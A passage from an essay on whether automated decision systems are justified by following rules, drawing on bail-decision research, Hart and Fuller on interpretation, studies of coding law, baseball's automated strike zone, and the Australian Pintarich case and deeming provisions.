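Rawls calls the impartial and consistent administration of rules "formal justice". Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, quote his view that formal justice "excludes significant kinds of injustices" by protecting people's legitimate expectations. They agree that arbitrary decisions are always wrong to some degree, although other considerations can outweigh that wrong. But formal justice doesn't depend on the content of the rules, so officials can administer unjust rules with perfect formal justice.

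These advantages matter more if human officials are inconsistent. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for evidence of this in bail hearings in Harris County, Texas. In 2019, after years of civil rights litigation, the county agreed to a court decree that gave magistrates more discretion over bail. In the more serious misdemeanour cases, a magistrate hears from both sides and then chooses between a personal bond, which releases the defendant without upfront payment, and a secured bond, which requires money. The study covers 22,361 cases that 21 magistrates decided between 2020 and 2025. The magistrates granted a personal bond in 17.5 per cent of them.

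The researchers tested whether a simple formula could reproduce each magistrate's decisions. They used decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions about facts such as the defendant's age and earlier warrants. For each magistrate, they generated every small tree that fitted the decisions well, then identified the cases that none of these trees predicted correctly. About 18 per cent of all cases were unexplainable in this sense, ranging from 2 to 33 per cent for individual magistrates.

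A review of the records of 100 cases that had seemed unexplainable found an explanation for each. Some had errors on the form, and others depended on charges outside the county that the data did not include. In a third group, the magistrate had relied on details of the case that the database did not record. For example, two defendants faced the same class of charge for assaulting a family member, but only one got a personal bond, because the violence in the other's case was worse.

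The researchers then dropped the unexplainable cases and fitted one small tree to each magistrate's remaining decisions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85 per cent of those decisions. They conclude that the magistrates generally behave algorithmically. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had already removed the cases that such trees fail to predict. Before the removal, the best trees matched between about 60 and 99 per cent of decisions, depending on the magistrate.

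The magistrates' trees also differed from one another. Age was important in predicting the decisions of all 21 magistrates. Whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most important variables for 12 of them. This doesn't prove that those 12 considered race, since race may be correlated with something they did consider. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for two of the magistrates disagreed 94 per cent of the time.

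The researchers measured consistency directly by matching similar cases. They report that a single magistrate decided two similar cases the same way about 76 per cent of the time, with most individual scores between 60 and 80 per cent. Two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing. That comparison assumes the two outcomes are equally likely. Two people who each refused personal bonds at random in 82.5 per cent of cases would agree about 71 per cent of the time, so 50 per cent is not an obvious baseline.

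The gap between 76 and 55 per cent is more informative. The matched cases were similar only in what the database recorded, so some of the inconsistency may reflect real differences that came out at the hearing. But details missing from the database should lower both figures. Unless the magistrates tended to hear different kinds of case, the gap suggests that a defendant's chance of a personal bond depended heavily on which magistrate was on duty.

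This supports part of the case for automation. If each magistrate already follows something like a rule, and the rules differ, then a single public rule would treat defendants more equally. But the county could get the same consistency by applying any one of the 21 trees to everybody, including the harshest, so consistency is no reason to choose one tree over another. A single tree would also not account for how violent an assault was, unless somebody started recording it.

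Manchanda and colleagues argue that people must remain available to correct an algorithm, for example when the data about a defendant is wrong, and they don't propose replacing magistrates with software. They also cite a study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which estimated that a model trained on bail data could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. If that estimate is right, it is a strong argument for using the model's predictions, but the argument rests on their accuracy rather than on conformity to a procedure.

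### The coin-flip objection

The philosopher David Estlund argues against the view that democratic decisions are legitimate because majority rule is a fair procedure. His argument is a problem for anyone who justifies a decision by the fairness of the procedure alone. If people disagree about two options, nothing is fairer than flipping a coin. Yet hardly anyone would choose laws that way, and Estlund doubts that a law chosen by a coin flip would give citizens a strong reason to obey it or the state a good justification for enforcing it. If voting is better than a coin flip, it must have some advantage besides fairness.

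Estlund answers that democratic procedures tend to produce just laws more often than chance would. This assumes a standard of justice independent of the vote, which some defenders of fair procedures would rather avoid. They can reply that voting, unlike a coin flip, tends to select what most people think best. This reply is less controversial, but it also relies on something other than fairness, since a coin flip is perfectly fair.

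The same problem would arise if the council gave the heating grant to every household with an even application number. A program could apply this rule without error, and anybody could check its answers. It would treat all even numbers alike, households could predict the result once they had their numbers, and accents and surnames would not affect the result. The rule would have every advantage that conformity and consistency can give the income rule.

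Most people would still think the income rule much easier to defend. A defender could say that low income is connected with need, or that the council's elected members chose to help poor households and the program carries out their choice. Either answer may be good, but it appeals to the rule's content or origin, and the program follows its rule equally well in both schemes.

Estlund's objection does not apply to the school lottery. If 90 children have equal claims to 60 places, no procedure could select children with stronger claims, so choosing at random is the fair way to allocate them. The objection therefore applies where there are reasons to prefer one result to another and choosing at random would mean ignoring them.

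### Which cases are alike?

The argument from consistency works only if a program that applies one rule to everybody treats like cases alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach deny this for many predictive systems. They accept what they call the Like Cases Maxim, that a just procedure treats similar cases similarly and different cases differently, but argue that an algorithm can apply its own measure of similarity perfectly and still violate the maxim.

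In their main example, a US mortgage lender uses a model to predict which applicants will fail to repay. The model is accurate and doesn't use protected attributes such as race or gender. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. Two others are a couple who live in a district where lenders once effectively refused loans to Black and other marginalised residents, a practice known as redlining. A fourth applicant is an equally bad risk but has suffered no comparable injustice. The model treats all four alike because their credit risk is the same.

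According to Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, the model does not account for a morally relevant difference. Structural injustice, meaning institutions and practices that systematically disadvantage some groups, helps explain why the first three applicants are bad risks. The model can be accurate without representing that injustice, but it stays accurate only as long as the injustice continues.

Removing race from the data does not solve the problem, because other facts, such as postcodes, stand in for it. Even temperature can do so, since formerly redlined neighbourhoods have more pavement and fewer trees, and so tend to be hotter. Leaving race out also makes it harder to find out how much race affects the results.

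Computer scientists have tried to write the Like Cases Maxim into the mathematics. Dwork and colleagues, whose 2012 work the philosophers discuss, require that for any two applicants x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d(x, y) measures how different applicants x and y are, on a scale from 0 to 1, M(x) gives the probability of each decision for x, and D measures how far apart the two applicants' sets of probabilities are. For example, if the distance between two applicants is 0.1, their chances of getting the loan may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

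An engineer can check whether a system satisfies this condition only after somebody has chosen d, and so decided what makes applicants alike. If d compares applicants by credit risk alone, the single mother and the fourth applicant are at distance zero and must get the same treatment. If d also reflects injustice, the lender may treat them differently. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach make a similar point about other formal measures of fairness. For example, somebody must decide which groups to compare before comparing their error rates.

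A defender could reply that this criticises the lender's criterion, not its procedure. In Rawls's account of formal justice, the existing norms determine which similarities are relevant, and the lender applied its norm, credit risk, equally to all four applicants. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach allow for this sort of disagreement when they say that readers may reject their broad definition of procedural justice and still accept their practical conclusions. Whether the criticism concerns the criterion or the procedure makes little difference to whether following the rules is enough. Either way, somebody has to justify using credit risk to decide which applicants are alike, and that takes more than showing that the model applied it correctly.

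A more troubling reply is that the alternative may also treat similar people differently. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want people to deliberate before they act on an algorithm's output. A loan officer should consider other options, such as a different interest rate, and offer a more lenient option if she is reasonably certain that injustice has disadvantaged an applicant in a relevant way. If she is too unsure, she may have to suspend judgement and gather more information. But the magistrates in Harris County could also weigh individual circumstances, and similar defendants often got different results. Loan officers might disagree just as much about whose disadvantage deserves a lower rate.

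Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that caution can conflict with strictly equal treatment, and hold that caution should usually take priority. They give good grounds for denying that applying one rule to everybody amounts to treating like cases alike. But their argument is moral, and it does not measure how consistently people would exercise caution. Whether human judgement would come closer to treating like cases alike is an empirical question, and the bail study gives some reason to doubt that it would.

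### Where the premise holds

Following a procedure justifies its result in a fairly small class of decisions. The people involved must have equal claims, or no claims at all, so that no independent standard favours one of them over another. The procedure must be fair and start from fair conditions, with everyone on the list who ought to be there. The institution must also have carried it out. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach agree that a fair coin toss is a pure procedure in Rawls's sense, but they don't think algorithmic decisions in general are.

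Allocating school places among children with equal claims belongs to this class, as does the order in which the State Department draws eligible visa applicants. A random choice of which tax returns to audit might also belong, if the tax authority has no reason to suspect one taxpayer more than another. In these cases, following the procedure provides much of the justification for the result. Evidence that it was followed is especially important because nobody can detect a rigged draw just by looking at who won.

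Following a procedure is not enough to justify decisions about guilt, tax owed or eligibility for benefits, because the facts and the law determine a right answer before any program runs. Some schemes combine a decision of this kind with one that a fair procedure can settle. If 300 households qualify for a heating grant and the budget covers 200, the council could reasonably draw lots among the 300. A household that loses a fair draw has no grounds to complain about the result, but a qualifying household does if it was left out of the draw because a clerk typed its income as 1,510 instead of 1,150.

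## Interpretation between the written rule and the program

Whether a household qualifies for the heating grant depends on what the council's resolution means by "household" and "income". Suppose a widow has a pension of 1,050 and lets her back room to a student, who earns 400 and pays her 200 in rent. If the student belongs to her household, the household's income is 1,450 and she gets nothing. If he doesn't, but his rent counts as income, her income is 1,250 and she still gets nothing. She qualifies only if he is outside the household and his rent doesn't count.

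The program compares one number with 1,200, so somebody has to choose one of these readings before it can decide her case. The claim that following the rules is enough applies only if the chosen reading is what the resolution means.

### Vehicles in the park

In a 1957 lecture, published the next year as *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart explained why general words leave such choices open. He imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. According to Hart, a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases around it.

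In *The Concept of Law*, Hart uses the term "open texture" for the way a rule's wording can leave some cases unsettled. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so their aim is partly unsettled too. A town that bans vehicles to keep its park quiet may never have considered whether to give up some of that quiet for children who enjoy an electric toy car. Somebody has to weigh the quiet against the children's enjoyment when the case arises, because the wording of the ban doesn't dictate the answer. Hart did not think lawmakers should try to remove all open texture, because they would be deciding cases they knew nothing about.

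The legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied in 1958 that even the core is less settled than Hart supposed. In his example, local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but it is far from obvious that the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller concluded that people find the ordinary car an easy case because they already have an idea of what the rule is for.

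In another of his examples, a rule makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a late train falls asleep at three in the morning, sitting upright. A second man has settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. A judge who went by the word "sleep" alone would fine the passenger and let the other man go.

On Hart's account, a programmer could encode the core and refer cases in the penumbra to somebody with authority to decide them. Fuller's account implies that the programmer can't identify the core from the words alone. A barrier that stopped everything with an engine would correctly stop cars, but it would also stop the memorial. Hart later accepted that a legal system has resources besides a rule's wording for settling what the rule requires.

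There is a sensible argument for sticking to the words anyway. A park keeper who may consult the purpose of the ban can also interpret that purpose in a way that lets his friends drive in. A town might therefore prefer a rule that occasionally gives a silly result to one that depends on the keeper's judgement. But somebody has to work out whether the town did prefer that before writing the code for the barrier, and doing so means interpreting the rule.

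### Going on in the same way

The council may not be able to settle these arguments by looking at how its officials decided earlier applications. Suppose they decided 300 by hand, and none of those households had a lodger. The files would fit a rule that counts everybody living at the address and a rule that leaves out lodgers equally well. Files about lodgers would settle that question but not others, such as whether to count a nephew who stays for the winter.

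Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a more general version of this problem in *Philosophical Investigations*. A teacher trains a pupil to write a series by adding 2 each time. The pupil continues correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he is going on in the same way. The examples he learned from all fit "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that", so the teacher can't refute him just by pointing to them.

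Saul Kripke turned this into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and defines a function called quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125, and not 5, the right answer, given what she meant by "plus" in the past. Her past answers can't settle it, because every sum she had done before agrees with both plus and quus. If she replies that she was following an instruction, such as counting two heaps of marbles together, the sceptic asks what she meant by "counting".

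Kripke extends the problem to machines. A computer program covers cases that nobody has tried yet, and if it adds, it prints 125. But a real machine can break down, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which of its answers are malfunctions. To identify them, one has to know which program the designer intended the machine to run. Running the program therefore determines an answer in the widow's case without showing that the answer is right.

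Kripke's argument applies to people as well as machines, so it gives the council no reason to prefer a clerk to a program. He suggests that we count someone as following a rule when her answers agree with those of her community. Many philosophers reject this as a reading of Wittgenstein, who thought there must be a way to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in practice. On either view, people hold one another to a rule by correcting mistakes. A program that makes a mistake about lodgers will repeat it every time until somebody corrects it.

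### Programmers who got the same law

Programmers rarely worry about philosophical doubts about adding, but experiments can show whether doubts about meaning affect the programs they write. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog and colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. This looks easy because, as Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* points out, speeding is a strict liability offence, so a driver's knowledge and intentions make no difference.

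The researchers fitted a sensor to a car and recorded its speed over an hour-long commute. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program that counted the violations and issued mock tickets. All of them had exact figures for the car's speed and the limit, but their programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit.

Part of the difficulty was deciding what counts as one offence. A police officer with a speed gun takes a single reading, but the sensor produced a continuous series. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) explains that the programmers had to decide whether to count each reading above the limit as a separate offence or a run of them as one, and whether a longer run made the offence more serious. Lawmakers who expected officers to enforce the limit had little reason to settle these questions.

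Some programmers were instructed to enforce the letter of the law and others its intent, a contrast that Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) also discusses. Another group received a specification that had gone through legal review, and its programs still differed, but less.

*Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) describes the programmers as computer science students. Professionals might have made fewer mistakes, but they would not have known from programming experience how many offences an hour of readings contains. In a later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog and his co-authors argue that lawmakers wrote some laws on the unstated assumption that enforcement would be lenient. If so, a program that tickets every driver going one mile an hour over the limit follows the wording of the law but enforces it more strictly than the lawmakers expected.

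Legal training doesn't remove the differences. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) had three legally trained research assistants encode sections of the Australian Copyright Act 1968 for up to 7.5 hours a week over two weeks. They used a language called Turnip. A coder defines "atoms", short statements that can be true or false, and then combines them into if–then rules.

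In the first week, the three coders worked without contact on exceptions that allow people to use protected works for purposes such as research or news reporting. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting, where they agreed on the main atoms, and then separately encoded other sections, on what copyright covers and what infringes it. The researchers measured the similarity of two coders' work by dividing the number of atoms or rules they shared by the average number each had written, both before and after tidying up the names, grammar and structure of the code.

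| Average similarity between coders | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

These figures exaggerate the disagreement about the law, because a coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two without changing how the program behaves. *ICAIL 2021*, a commentary on a conference where Witt presented the work, also objects that different encodings need not reflect different interpretations. Witt and colleagues also caution that they had only three participants, who encoded different sections each week.

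The individual differences between the coders' versions are better evidence. Section 40 protects fair dealing "for the purpose of research or study". One coder made "research or study" a single atom, while another separated them. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so the single atom risked departing from the law. Another part of the section lists matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard. Two coders encoded this as an obligation, but the third left the obligation out. Checking that the code was valid Turnip would not have shown which version was right.

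The assistants also found phrases they couldn't reduce to rules, such as "sufficient acknowledgment of the work". They put an asterisk in the descriptions of many such atoms to show that a person would have to interpret them. In a 2024 paper, which Research Features summarises, Huggins and colleagues explore how coders' choices can distort regulation.

### Errors that nobody noticed

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, found that people who turn law into code often don't realize they are unsure, so they may not know to ask for help. The researchers asked 15 teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that would tell debtors how the law applied to them. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student.

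The passage lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts for fraud, child support and some student loans. Courts agree that its structure requires them to consider each debt separately, but they disagree about what "undue hardship" means. A student debt can be cancelled if repaying it would cause such hardship, and American courts use two standards to decide whether it would. Under the stricter standard, debtors must prove that repayment would leave them without a minimal standard of living, that this is likely to continue, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. The other standard lets a judge consider all the relevant circumstances.

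Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice and tended to make the law harsher than it is. Adding a law student did not prevent this. The participants didn't recognise the errors, and the computer scientists in particular were too confident that their tools would be useful. The computer scientists spent a median of about 7 minutes researching the law online, compared with about 31 minutes for the law students.

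Several teams misread even the settled part, thinking that a person who had committed fraud could escape the resulting debt by taking out a student loan. One computer scientist said this didn't seem right, but thought the statute allowed it. Fuller would probably have told him to trust his doubt, since Congress had no conceivable reason to reward fraud that way.

Escher and colleagues warn against applying their results to large companies with long timelines and established testing. The teams they studied were small, had at most five hours, and had little experience with legal software, so their work was more like a volunteer project than commercial tax software development.

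But governments have put misread rules into use. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron describes the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state began using in 2004. By 2007, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that the law did not contain. Escher and colleagues mention another, which made the system ask applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared in no statute, regulation or guidance.

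The software could apply a limit on assets correctly and still wrongly refuse a cancer patient, because the limit should not have been in the program. Citron worries partly that such errors change policy. When an agency changes a rule openly, people can object before it takes effect. In Colorado, programmers changed the rules by translating them incorrectly into code, and patients learned of the change when the system refused them.

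### Seven years of defining a strike

Baseball is a test case with a precise written rule, good measuring equipment and plenty of time. A pitcher throws the ball towards a batter. If the batter doesn't swing, an umpire decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an invisible box above home plate. The pitch is a strike, which counts against the batter, if it passed through the zone, and otherwise a ball, which counts against the pitcher.

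Major League Baseball began experimenting in 2019 with the Automated Ball-Strike System, which tracks each pitch and calls it a ball or a strike. In *Inside Baseball*, Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) traced the system's development by interviewing seven league executives and eleven fans, attending games and studying documents. They found that the league took seven years to settle how to use the system, and that the strike zone it adopted differs from the one in the rulebook.

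| | Rulebook | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Midpoint between the batter's shoulders and the top of the trousers, when ready to swing | 53.5% of standing height |
| Bottom | Just below the kneecap, when ready to swing | 27% of standing height |
| Shape | Three-dimensional box | Flat plane |
| Position | Over home plate | At the midpoint of the plate |

The league replaced stance with height for technical reasons. After using height in the early trials, it tried a stance-based zone in 2023, with the bottom at the bend of the back knee and the top 8 inches above the middle of the hips. Executives were concerned about the reliability of the data, and according to a league document, the system had no measurement point between the hip joint and the shoulder. So the league went back to height. Under the rulebook, a six-foot batter who crouches has a smaller zone than one who stands upright.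 The automated system gives both the same zone, from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground.

The league chose the percentages to make the game more exciting. It wanted batters to hit more balls into play, with fewer strikeouts and fewer walks (a walk sends the batter to first base after four balls). It tried setting the top of the zone at 56 and 51 per cent of the batter's height and the bottom at 28 and 27 per cent. But shrinking the zone to reduce strikeouts led to more walks. The final figures slightly reduced strikeouts in testing and produced a zone a little smaller than the one umpires had been calling. For a six-foot batter, tops of 56 and 51 per cent are 3.6 inches apart, which is more than the width of a baseball.

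The league replaced the rulebook's three-dimensional strike zone with a flat plane because of curveballs, which drop sharply as they cross the plate. Under the rulebook, a curveball that clips any part of the zone is a strike, but umpires usually call it a ball. Players complained when the 2019 system used the three-dimensional zone. The league switched to a plane in 2021, tried it at the front of the plate and farther back, and moved it to the midpoint in 2023. An executive recalled umpires warning that if they called certain pitches strikes, "the dugouts are going to go crazy" and the system would lose its integrity. The league also widened the zone from 17 to 19 inches in 2020 and returned it to 17 in 2023.

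The league then had to decide how often to use the system. In the early trials, the system called every pitch. From 2022, the league also tested a challenge format, in which an umpire calls every pitch and a team may appeal to the system until two of its appeals have failed. In 2024, the league surveyed people about which arrangement they preferred.

| Preferred arrangement | Players and coaches | Fans |
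|---|---|---|
| Umpire's calls, with challenges | 54% | 47% |
| Umpire makes every call | 38% | 30% |
| System makes every call | 8% | 23% |

The league chose challenges for its 2026 regular season. Wang and colleagues link the choice to the game's respect for gamesmanship. Catchers practise "framing", making small movements so that a borderline pitch looks like a strike. Framing would be useless if a machine made every call, but challenges preserve it and give teams a new decision to make. In the top minor league in 2024, teams made an average of 3.9 challenges a game, covering about 1 per cent of pitches.

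The survey measured people's preferences, which they could hold for many reasons besides accuracy. League officials put the tracking system's median error at 0.17 inches and were 99 per cent confident that it would be within 0.48 inches. That is far less than the 3.6 inches between the tops of the strike zone that the league tried. Much of the difference between the rulebook and the machine therefore came from choices about what to enforce.

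Wang and colleagues conclude that enforcement technology is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation to it. They compare it to an umpire in an old joke who claims that pitches "ain't nothin'" until he calls them. This fairly describes what a batter faces once a team has challenged a call, but it is less persuasive as an account of what the rule is. Hart's distinction between a final ruling and a correct one still applies, and a fan can compare the automated zone with the rulebook and find that they differ.

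A sports league can accept that difference because it controls both the rulebook and the machine. If it prefers the flat plane, it can amend the rulebook to match. But Colorado's programmers had no power to amend Medicaid law. If their software had been the rule, the cancer patients would have had no mistake to complain about.

The baseball trials also count against insisting on the literal text. The 2019 system used a strike zone closer in shape to the rulebook's than any later system did, and its calls on curveballs seemed wrong to the people who knew the game best. The league may well have been right to change it, but for reasons of fairness to batters and pitchers and how the game works, since the machine would apply either version equally well.

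### Interpreting once, in advance and openly

A defender can accept all this and reply that human officials interpret rules too, usually without explaining how. One clerk counts the student's rent as income, another doesn't, and neither writes down why. The defender would rather settle the question once, before any applications arrive, and publish the answer. Every household with a lodger would then get the same treatment, and critics could object to the interpretation before it harmed anyone. Catala's paragraph-by-paragraph code makes this checking easier, and Finland requires authorities to draw up processing rules before they automate decisions.

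Lawmakers could also do more of the interpreting themselves. One argument in Law School Policy Review's *LSPR's Blog Symposium on "Rules as Code"* (2025) is that statutes drafted with coding in mind leave coders fewer gaps to fill with their own interpretations. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) objects that unclear regulations let programmers decide what is legally correct, and suggests that a legislature could go further and make the algorithm or its implementation the official law.

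If the council adopted its comparison as the official text, the program could no longer misstate the resolution. But the widow would still have to enter her income, and the comparison doesn't specify whether rent counts, so that question would arise when she filled in the form instead of when the program was written. Any mistakes in the code would also become law. If a town adopted the code for its barrier as the text of its vehicle ban, it would ban Fuller's memorial, whether or not anyone had considered it.

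The reply is still strong, because people can interpret rules carefully when they write code. But doing so is demanding. The coder needs authority from the council to choose a reading, which programming skill doesn't give her. She also has to notice that there is a choice to make, which the bankruptcy teams often failed to do. Witt and colleagues recommend that a coder start with the words of the statute, read them in the context of the whole act, consider its purpose and return to the words. If the meaning is still unclear, she may need earlier court decisions and other legal aids. They also recommend then testing the code against decided cases. They think a team needs expertise in the relevant area of law, statutory interpretation and programming.

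Openness requires more than publishing the program. A reader who sees `income_last_month` compared with 1,200 can't tell whether rent from lodgers counts as income. The coder has to record in ordinary language that it does, who decided this and why, and somebody outside the team has to be able to challenge the decision.

It is even harder to interpret a rule only once. Australian courts decide a question only when somebody has an immediate right, duty or liability at stake, so a coder there can't ask a judge in advance whether her reading is correct. Witt and colleagues point out that a court may reinterpret the same words in a later case with slightly different facts. Some questions, such as whether a news report sufficiently acknowledged a work, depend on facts that nobody has yet, so the coder has to mark them for a person to decide. She also needs a way to find the people who received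 decisions based on a reading that a court has since rejected.

If the widow asks why she didn't get the grant, a council that has done this work can explain why it counts a lodger's rent and how she can dispute that. Showing her that the program ran correctly would not answer her question.

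## Whether a decision needs a mind behind it

Suppose the council has settled what "income" means, and the program refuses a household that had 1,900 last month. No official considered this household or decided to refuse it. If a clerk had handled the application by hand, her conclusion would have made the refusal the council's decision, and the household could have held her to account. She would also have had a chance to understand the case and so notice anything odd about it.

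Anyone who thinks that no one's intention is needed has to show that the council can do without each of these or get it from somewhere else. These don't always occur together, even when humans decide. A distracted clerk can sign a refusal she hasn't understood, and a mayor may have to answer for refusals he never saw.

### The tax office's letter

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen when an official letter is sent without anyone having reached a conclusion. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the tax office sent him a statement for about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to remit (cancel) all the interest, which the law allows in certain circumstances.

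The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart. He had authority to grant it in full, but wrongly believed that he could remit no more than 75,000 dollars. He and Pintarich spoke by phone in early December. According to Celantano's note, Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered the interest, but Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February 2015, it would "all be over and done with". He asked for that in writing to take to his bank.

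Celantano entered some details into one of the hundreds of bulk-letter templates that the office used. The system produced a letter bearing a Deputy Commissioner's name and sent it without Celantano reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept 839,115.43 dollars by 30 January 2015 and described this "payout figure" as including an estimated amount of interest. Celantano could not explain in court how the sentence about interest got into the letter.

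The figure was only about 17,000 dollars more than the tax alone, so the letter appeared to cancel nearly all the interest. Pintarich's bank lent him money based on the letter, and he paid on the due date. The office kept considering his request for remission as though it were still open.

| Date | Event | Australian dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2014 | Statement of tax and interest owed | 1,156,787.72 |
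| 8 December 2014 | "Payout figure" in the letter | 839,115.43 |
| 30 January 2015 | Pintarich pays | 839,115.43 |
| 15 May 2015 | Office refuses most of the remission and demands the interest | 344,604.90 |
| 18 August 2015 | Office refuses again; amount now owed | 361,222.47 |

In May 2016 the office agreed to cancel part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already used its power in December 2014 and could not use it again.

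All three appeal judges read the letter as he did, but he lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to remit interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and nobody else had considered it, so under this test no decision had been made, despite what the letter said.

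The majority took these two requirements from an earlier case about a refugee tribunal. A tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to staff, and new submissions arrived later the same day. Nobody doubted that he had reached a conclusion, and the dispute was over whether he could still change it. The majority acknowledged this difference but saw no reason not to apply the same general account of a decision to tax interest. They accepted that people might think the result unfair and that it might make official letters less reliable, but they thought such a mismatch was unlikely to arise often.

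Justice Kerr dissented. He pointed out that a court's order is still a decision even when it doesn't express what the judge intended. He saw no difference between Celantano's letter and one that an officer dictates, gets back with a typing error and signs without checking. He also relied on a case in which a shire received two applications to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The shire had refused one by granting the other, even without explicitly thinking about the refusal. Kerr would have asked whether Celantano's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. He thought it artificial that the office could stand by the payment date in the letter and disown the part about interest.

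The ruling is narrow. The judges considered only whether there had been a decision at all, because the tax office chose not to argue that the letter was a legally defective decision, which an agency may sometimes disregard and make again. Pintarich also asked to argue that the letter had created a contract, or that the office could not go back on an assurance he had relied on. The court refused because he had not raised these points at trial. Had he done so, the office might have called different evidence.

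In October 2018 the High Court refused him leave to appeal because his case had insufficient prospects of success. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, calls this a missed opportunity to reconsider what counts as a decision. She reports that a senior tax official later told a Senate hearing that the office would take steps to make its automatic letters reliable.

People usually ask for a human mind behind a decision to protect the person it affects, but in this case the requirement protected the agency. The agency ran the letter system and employed the only witness to what its officer had been thinking, while Pintarich had only the letter. The majority said an agency would usually need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect its conclusion, but that is a modest safeguard if the evidence comes mainly from the agency's own staff.

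The case also counts against the claim that following the rules is enough. Suppose the letter software followed its instructions exactly and inserted the sentence about interest whenever an officer chose that template. The letter would have had procedural validity, but on the majority's reasoning it would still not have been a decision to remit. Kerr would have treated the letter as binding on the office because of Celantano's authority and how the letter looked to its recipient, neither of which depends on whether the software followed its instructions.

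### Deeming provisions

Parliaments can remove the need for a mental process by passing a deeming provision, a clause that treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official. The act usually also allows the official to arrange for a program to make decisions under certain sections. A decision made this way exists in law whether or not the program thinks or the official considered the case.

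Justice Kerr cited an example from the Business Names Registration Act 2011. Services Australia's *Social Security Guide* refers to another, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, which lets the head of the department arrange for programs to make decisions. Huggins mentions a 2017 news article that listed 29 such provisions across 11 federal agencies. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to a Senate committee, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) put the number at 46 by 2024.

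Deeming provisions can help the people affected as well as the agencies. If an act gives a right to appeal against "a decision of the Secretary", someone refused by a program can use that right only if the refusal counts as the Secretary's decision. But a deeming provision settles only whose decision it is, and the decision can still be wrong or unlawful. Computerworld's *Digital push by Veterans’ Affairs to avoid Centrelink-style missteps* describes a bill on veterans' payments under which a program's decisions would still have to meet every requirement of the relevant legislation.

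A deeming provision might not have helped Pintarich. Celantano used a program to produce a letter, not to decide about the interest, and the letter's text went further than he intended. A clause that covers decisions made by programs may not apply when a program only misreports what an official has decided.

### A state of mind without a person

In 2026 the Australian government proposed a broader deeming provision for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. The scheme had 774,456 participants at the end of March, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Under the bill, the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme could use computer programs to approve some participants' plans and pay or reject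 claims.

Section 59B(4), as introduced in May, let the chief executive automate actions that involve exercising discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney knew of no earlier Australian law that explicitly allowed discretionary decisions to be automated.

The wording survived the lower house's amendments of 1 July, and the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the government's clause-by-clause account of the amended bill, still lists all three items. The Senate debated further amendments on 18 August. The Department of Health's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) summarises them and mentions no change to the automation provisions. The Department of Health's *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill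 2026* confirms that Parliament then passed the bill. Section 59B(4) therefore appears to have become law largely as the government proposed, although a summary of amendments is weaker evidence than the text of the act.

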